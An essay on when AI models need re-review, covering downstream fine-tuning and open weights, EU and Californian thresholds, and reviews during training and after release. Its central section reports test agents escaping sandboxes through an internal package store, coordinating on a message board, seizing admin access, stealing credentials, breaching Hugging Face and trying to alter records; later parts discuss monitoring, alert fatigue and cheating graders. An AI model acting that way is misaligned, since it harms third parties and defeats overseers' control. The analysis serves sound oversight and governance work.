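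## Changes made by people other than the developer

Most rules on re-review bind the organisation that makes or owns the system. This works for a munition, because the army that owns it controls its software. But customers and strangers can change a general-purpose model without asking its developer. How the people making a change got access to the model mainly determines who can notice, test or stop it.

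| Who makes the change | Who can see it | Who could test the result | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer of the developer's fine-tuning service | The customer and the developer | Both | Both |
| A company that builds a harness | The company, while the developer sees only requests and answers | The company, or a developer that builds a similar harness | The company, or the developer by closing its account |
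| Someone who downloads the weights | Only that person, unless they share the result | That person, and anyone they share it with | Nobody else can be sure of stopping it |

### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

An insurer might fine-tune a model on ten years of its own decisions so that a chatbot can assess who qualifies for car insurance. The insurer uploads the records, but the developer trains the model on its own computers and keeps the new weights. A review gate would be fairly easy to add, because the insurer can't use the new version until the developer makes it available.

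It is harder to know what to test. If the old decisions were unfair to some groups, the new version may be too. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, use a similar chatbot as an example. They want the developer to test the original model on standard tasks, and the customer to test the modified version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps the original, either party can ask both versions the same question to find out whether the fine-tuning caused a bad answer.

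The insurer is more likely to notice unfair refusals, but it probably won't check whether its chatbot has become more willing to help with hacking. The developer has reason to check, since narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. It could run the same automated safety tests on every customer's version, though these might miss a problem that appears only when the chatbot answers insurance questions.

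### Harnesses that other companies build

A company that builds a harness around a model doesn't change the model's weights. The developer may be able to work out from the company's requests which tools the model has, but it can't see everything the company's software does with the model's answers.

The company can test its whole product before selling it. The developer can try its model in popular public harnesses, but not in a private one. If the developer notices something dangerous, it can close the company's account, but by then people may have been using the product for months. The company may also be able to switch to another developer's model.

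The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the original developer as the provider of the model, meaning the party responsible for it under the EU AI Act, and a company that builds a product on the model as the provider of the resulting system. The Act's duties to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks apply only to model providers.

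A system provider has few duties unless the product has a high-risk use, such as recruitment. Hacker and Holweg argue that an employer who screens a few job applicants with ChatGPT becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. The employer has changed only the software's purpose. By contrast, a company's product might not fall into any high-risk category even if its harness makes a model much better at breaking into computers. The model's developer would then have to reassess the model if the change was material, but it would need to find out about the harness first.

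As an unusual exception, a company that builds a model into a product for the European market becomes the provider of the model as well as the system if the model's developer has clearly ruled out its use in the EU.

### Downloaded weights

Someone who downloads a model can alter it without anyone else knowing. If they share the altered version, anyone can test it and the website hosting it can take it down, but the website can't delete copies people have already downloaded. In the safety documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI acknowledges that others will make their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe.

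A licence can forbid dangerous uses, which gives the developer grounds to sue people it can identify. In the EU, a developer that restricts modification gives up some exemptions that the AI Act grants to open-source models. The Commission allows specific, reasonable safety terms, but according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), it hasn't defined which terms qualify. This uncertainty matters less for the most capable models, because models with systemic risk don't get those exemptions anyway.

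### The European one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

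For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the line is 3 × 10^25.

| Modification | Extra training computation | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| A new harness | None | No |
| Fine-tuning that costs 1% of the original training | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| Further training that costs 30% | 2.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Further training that costs 40% | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning doesn't usually change the size, so a modifier would reach the threshold only with about a third as much data as the original developer used. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines describe the rule as primarily forward-looking, because few modifications may meet it now but more could later.

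If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original training used and can't reasonably estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its own thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

In the example, the fallback line would be one-ninth of the ordinary one. A customer of a secretive developer could therefore become a provider after much less fine-tuning than a customer of an open one. The 1% fine-tune would still be under the fallback line, but four together would exceed it. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications should be added together, and advises companies to keep a running total.

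Modifiers who cross the threshold have duties only for what they changed. For example, they must document the modification and summarise the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

### Why the Commission uses computation

Training computation is a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission sets the threshold as a share of the computation used to train the original model because training on the same new documents takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. It also reasons that a developer can't foresee how such extensive changes by someone else will affect a model's risks, so whoever makes the changes should assess those risks.

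The Commission accepts that computation is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The main objection is that a change that uses little computation can matter more than one that uses a lot. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. Such fine-tuning would probably use far less than a third of the original computation. If the law doesn't make that organisation a provider, nobody has to assess the resulting hate bot, because the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning.

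Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with a check on whether the modification creates a new risk or increases an existing one. The risk check would catch the hate bot, and could catch a dangerous harness if regulators applied it to whole systems. But it would be harder to follow than a computation threshold, because a small company can add up its computing bills but may not know whether its fine-tuning has made a model better at hacking. Hacker and Holweg consider test scores and model size to be crude proxies too.

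The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle decide that a modification below it was significant. A company that relied on the *General FAQ* probably wouldn't expect this, because the FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those in which a modification exceeds one third.

### Who is responsible below the line

Neither the Act nor the guidelines clearly assign responsibility for smaller modifications. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the modifier has no legal duty to tell the provider about its changes, and Hacker and Holweg note that the provider often won't know about the fine-tuning.

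Orrick proposes putting the missing duties into contracts. A developer can require customers to report modifications promptly, allow audits, and stay within agreed limits on fine-tuning. It can also make them cover any fines that their changes cause. This suits a company that licenses a model to 50 known customers, but a developer that publishes its weights has no practical way to audit everyone who downloads them.

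A footnote to the guidelines suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, control of the weights may determine whether the customer or the original provider counts as the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a separate FAQ in which the Commission's AI Office explains that duties can depend on how much the model is modified and who controls the resulting system. On that reading, a developer would find it hard to disclaim responsibility for fine-tuning that customers do on its computers.

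### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers more clearly responsible for other people's changes. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

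Copies with less fine-tuning counted as "derivatives" of the original. The law firm Foley (2024) explains that the bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. According to Inside Global Tech, derivatives also included copies combined with other software. The bill therefore covered at least some harnesses, which the European one-third rule can't cover.

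California's threshold was a fixed amount of computation, so it was stricter than the European one for very large models. Someone modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have crossed it after using 10% of the original computation, compared with a third in Europe. The bill wouldn't have applied to the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

An earlier version of SB 1047 set the threshold at one quarter of the original model's training compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes a provision that required developers to give people who fine-tuned their models enough information to work out whether they had crossed it. If Europe imposed a similar duty, modifiers would need the fallback values much less often.

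The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down. Mowshowitz notes that an amendment limited this to computers within the developer's custody or control, so the developer of an open-weight model wouldn't have had to shut down other people's copies. But before publishing the weights, it would still have had to consider what others might do with them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill counted a dangerous ability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning or other changes.

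### Testing the worst plausible modification

A developer can't monitor downloaded copies, but before release it can try to make the most dangerous version of the model that someone else could produce. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that developers of open-weight models test a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious person could feasibly make. Reviewers learn more from these tests than from the behaviour of the released version, because an attacker doesn't have to use the model as released.

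*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it released in August 2025. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They then made versions that no longer refused dangerous requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or computer security.

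The researchers compared the results with those of three other companies' open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Further training made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than human experts. The modified version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

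The training helped little in computer security. The modified model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every model failed in the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, and extra practice at hacking didn't fix them.

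Repeated attempts might partly compensate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would probably get caught.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified versions didn't reach High. The researchers also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss on most biology tests. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

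### How much the test can prove

OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match, so the study was a much harder test than checking whether the released model refused bad requests. But a real attacker could have had advantages the researchers lacked. The researchers used simple harnesses, for instance, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

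Wallace and colleagues compared a modified version of OpenAI's gpt-oss with unmodified versions of other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

A larger problem is that the test happened once, while the weights remain available indefinitely. People can combine them with harnesses and training methods that didn't exist in August 2025. When a new technique appears, reviewers of a closed model can repeat the test and withdraw the model if it fails. If an open-weight model fails, reviewers can only warn people. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover every later improvement for as long as people use the model.

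OpenAI also had an interest in the result. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method from outside but did not evaluate whether the weights should be released. An outside reviewer with power over the release would have had to decide whether staying below the High capability threshold was enough to justify it.

### The dispute over publishing weights

Once weights are public, the developer can't take them back. If OpenAI had published the weights of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it could have offered a corrected version but couldn't have made anyone switch. Mistakenly withholding weights is easier to correct, since the developer can still publish them later.

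Publication also makes outside scrutiny possible. For example, two of the later studies of emergent misalignment relied on open models. With a closed model, researchers can do only what the developer's service and terms allow. The Commission's guidelines also cite the AI Act's statement that open-source models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.

Someone who downloads a model controls when their copy changes. A hospital that runs its own copy to book appointments can go on using the version it tested for another ten years, and no company can alter it. For a narrow product like this, open weights can therefore limit how much the system changes after testing. However, other people can download the same model and turn it into a hacking tool.

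Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag also holds for hacking, a developer that withholds a dangerous ability from its closed model gives defenders only about four months to repair their software before an open-weight model offers something similar. That time could still be very useful to a company with known flaws to fix.

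The short lag is also an argument for publication, because withholding one model achieves little if attackers can already download another that is nearly as good. Wallace and colleagues relied on this comparison more than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because so little can be done once the weights are public. But they warned that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels of capability without any large jump. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a hacking test, and developers withhold only models that would raise the record by more than five points. Five releases that each add four points would raise the record to 60%, and developers would have withheld none of them. Reviewers therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with models already available.

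A developer could also offer a model through its own service for six months before publishing the weights. Users would find some of the faults while the developer could still withdraw the model, although this wouldn't reveal what people could do by altering the weights. The delay also has a commercial cost, because a competitor's open model might overtake the developer's in the meantime.

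## Reviews before training, during internal use and after release

Most reviews of general-purpose models happen shortly before release. A model may already have done harm by then, because developers spend weeks or months training it, testing it and using it internally. Reviewers also can't examine tools and techniques that people will add after release.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that test results should influence whether a developer continues training a risky model. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers repeat their risk assessments when they learn something new about a released model. Developers adopted reassessment after release sooner than reviews during training. They began to take reviews during training much more seriously after July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never meant to release attacked another company.

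### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the problem to May.

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. They installed software from Artifactory, which OpenAI ran internally as a store of approved packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own.

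| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet by making Artifactory fetch pages for them | A team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gave themselves administrator access to Artifactory during a hacking test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
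| 4–7 July | Kept Artifactory so busy that it stopped working | Took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet by a new route, set up a new message board and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | Had not yet noticed |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Had not yet noticed |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own research systems | Followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

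The hacking tests came from a set called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program through a given flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, and had switched off the filters its products use to block hacking, as testers often do. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

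Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

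OpenAI and METR explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag within hours, but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. It says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

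If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack. METR based its account on the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but it had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

The agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

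### Which review would have applied

No release review would have stopped the research model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, whatever the company plans to do with them. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until September.

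OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers externally deployed models. It also covers internal models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. This provision fits the events of July fairly well, but its wording lets OpenAI decide which cases count.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale that month, so OpenAI had approved it for release. The approval covered Sol with the product's filters and standing instructions, but the agents in the test ran without them. OpenAI later found that its product harness and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times less likely in these tests. So the approval may have been sound for customers without showing that the test was safe.

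Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The clearest chance to intervene came on 7 July, when hacking tests resumed after agents had taken over Artifactory. Engineers had blocked the routes they knew about, but agents found another within hours. On-call staff had found the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand its importance.

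A good time for a review gate is before a test restarts after a breach. Reviewers could have asked for an account of everything the agents had done with administrator access, and for proof that the agents couldn't get out another way. This is easier to see in hindsight, since in early July staff were dealing with an outage and a flaw in another company's software, and had apparently fixed both.

### What the training pauses cost

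OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It had also paused work in its research clusters where frontier models could execute code, according to its August account of its new safeguards. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards successful attempts.

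Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it collected evidence from smaller runs. This worked much like a review gate, except that OpenAI both chose and judged the evidence.

In September, despite the new safeguards, an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

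Pauses and monitoring are expensive. OpenAI's monitoring now covers all training and testing with tools for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above. It uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At that rate, monitoring $10 million worth of computing would add about $2 million. A competitor that skipped monitoring could spend that money on a better model.

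InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for standards that every company would follow. In the proposal, OpenAI complains that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories took comparable precautions. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Common standards would remove the disadvantage of being careful only if somebody enforced them, and OpenAI's proposal does not settle how they would be enforced.

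### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that AI developers write one before developing a model as well as before deploying it.

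OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

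The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines' recommendations, several of which match failures from the summer.

| What went wrong | What the guidelines recommend |
|---|---|
| Agents faced tasks they couldn't complete as intended | Check the training tasks by hand and with AI agents |
| Training rewarded some agents for cheating | Adjust the graders to penalise it |
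| Agents escaped through a supporting service | Have advanced models attack the sandbox and every service it can reach |
| Agents tried to alter records of what they had done | Keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite |
| The test continued after an alert | Page a member of staff and pause the run automatically |

The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. If a grader penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and people monitoring its reasoning would no longer have advance warning.

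A safety case written before training starts can't include test results for the finished model, so it has to rest on how earlier models behaved and how well the sandbox contains them. Reviewers then need to review the model again as it changes. OpenAI's investigators found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more common over one of the runs that produced the research model. Someone comparing saved versions halfway through might have seen the rise, but OpenAI looked for it only after the attack.

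The other weakness is that the developer both writes the case and judges it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that handle releases may review these decisions too, but no outsider has to agree.

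Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft. Under such rules, a developer would have to convince someone who gains nothing from the training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thinks that following them fully would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

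OpenAI's later proposal for common standards would also require companies to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI wants to define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A new harness could make a model far better at hacking without changing its perplexity or its training computation, so thresholds based on either would miss the improvement. The proposal would therefore depend on the other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity.

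### Internal use as a trial

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a model for real work, and they can find faults that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff, saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not covered, and paused access.

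Engineers then built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, they replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was low severity. This is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with the failures it knew about, but the replay can't show how the model would behave in a new situation.

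OpenAI has since required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use the model. A gate at this stage can prevent harm that a release review can't, because a model used inside the company may have access to the company's code and internal systems.

### Staged release

OpenAI released Astra in stages, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended for risky models. Staged release divides one large decision into several smaller ones, each based partly on what happened in the previous stage. For a model that is good at hacking, the stages might look like this.

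| Before access widens to | Reviewers would need to see |
|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The model stays inside its sandbox when it has a reason to leave |
| A few vetted security companies | Staff have used it for a month without a serious unauthorised action |
| Paying customers | The filters block requests for attacks, and the security companies can't easily get round them |
| Everyone | Monitoring detects misuse in time to close an account before much harm occurs |
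| Anyone who downloads the weights | The most dangerous version that testers can make stays below a fixed limit |

The size of each step affects how many failures the next group of users may suffer. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate after *n* uses without a failure is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage allows *k* times as many uses, the expected number of failures is below

(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*.

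If each stage is ten times the size of the last, reviewers can therefore expect fewer than 30 failures in the next one, whether they are moving from 1,000 uses to 10,000 or from one million to ten million. If each stage is only twice the size, they can expect fewer than six. But going from 1,000 uses to ten million takes fourteen doublings, compared with four tenfold steps. If each stage lasted two weeks, the doublings would take more than six months and the tenfold steps about two.

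The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the limits double. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, which isn't true for misuse. Vetted security companies have little reason to attack a hospital, but some of the people who sign up once anyone can join may want to. Reviewers therefore need people to attack the safeguards at each stage, instead of relying on the good behaviour of the first users.

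Updating a model between stages causes a further problem, because the earlier uses involved a different version. A developer could restart at a smaller stage after any update that adds a tool or lets the model work alone for longer, and continue as planned after an update that only makes the model cheaper to run.

### Watching a released model

After a model's general release, reviewers can reassess it on a fixed schedule or when something goes wrong. Anthropic's risk reports and the EU's Code of Practice both follow a schedule. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar six-monthly commitment from OpenAI, which will also revise its reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

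Scheduled reviews catch slow changes that nobody thought were big enough to report. But if reviews happen every six months and a new technique is equally likely to appear at any time, people will have been using it for an average of three months before the next review.

Monitoring is faster, as long as somebody acts on it. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The system's designers knew about that incident when they built it, so it might do worse against something new. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

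An hour is short compared with the 13 hours that the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers, but it is far too long if a model publishes stolen medical records, which takes seconds and can't be undone. To prevent that kind of harm, a developer has to block the action in advance or require the model to get permission.

Reviewers can also tire of alerts. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would get about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than one in 100 would be real. Checking them at half an hour each would take about 500 hours. Reviewers who had dismissed hundreds of false alarms might well dismiss a real one.

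OpenAI first passes suspicious activity to an automated investigator, which can page staff. If the investigator removed 99% of the false alarms in the example and none of the real ones, about 19 alerts would remain, nearly half of them real. The company would then depend on the investigator to tell real alerts from false ones, so staff should regularly check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

Incident reports let people outside the company learn from a failure too, but lawmakers have to define what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The warning signs at OpenAI in May and June might not have qualified under many definitions, since no outsider had yet reported any harm.

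### Restricting and withdrawing a model

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed that developers prepare for problems discovered after release. A developer could restrict particular users, limit how often people use a model, remove a feature, or shut the model down. They advised developers to keep control over access, since these measures don't work on weights that other people have already downloaded.

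Measures short of withdrawing a model are useful because withdrawal hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. If a model can attack other computers only when it has a tool for running code, the developer can switch off that tool while a hospital's booking assistant keeps working. For faults that affect every answer, the developer needs an earlier version to return to, as OpenAI had when it reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day.

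U.S. export controls forced the most abrupt withdrawal so far, cutting off two Anthropic models from 12 June to 1 July 2026. One was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. There was no set test for the models to pass, so customers had little basis for predicting when access would return.

An interruption of nearly three weeks would be serious for a business that had built its product on one model, which is a reason to plan for withdrawal rather than rule it out. A developer could keep the last approved version available as a substitute, and customers with critical systems could test another company's model in advance. Without such plans, officials will find it harder to withdraw a model as more people come to depend on it, even though its faults can then harm more people.

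### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use, which an evaluator who gets access a few weeks before release can't do.

The closest precedent from before those promises is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

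OpenAI also limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It did not ask the investigators to assess its response or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although METR stated that any important removals had been disclosed.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls.

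In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if companies wouldn't offer it. METR also wants future investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, which METR accepts could take weeks or months.

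Better access would not give an evaluator the authority to stop a developer. METR arrived after the tests had ended and had no authority over what OpenAI did next. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Under a federal blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, government testers would have to evaluate each model before release, but they couldn't block the release. The developer could release the model even if the testers missed their deadline.

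A full veto would give great power over a company's work to a few evaluators, who can also make mistakes. A limited power to pause would be easier to justify. For example, an embedded evaluator could be allowed to halt a training run or test for 72 hours, after which a committee of the company's board would have to decide in writing whether to continue. An evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June could have used those three days to find out why agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages. If the alert had proved harmless, OpenAI would have lost three days of one test, compared with the two weeks of training it gave up in August.
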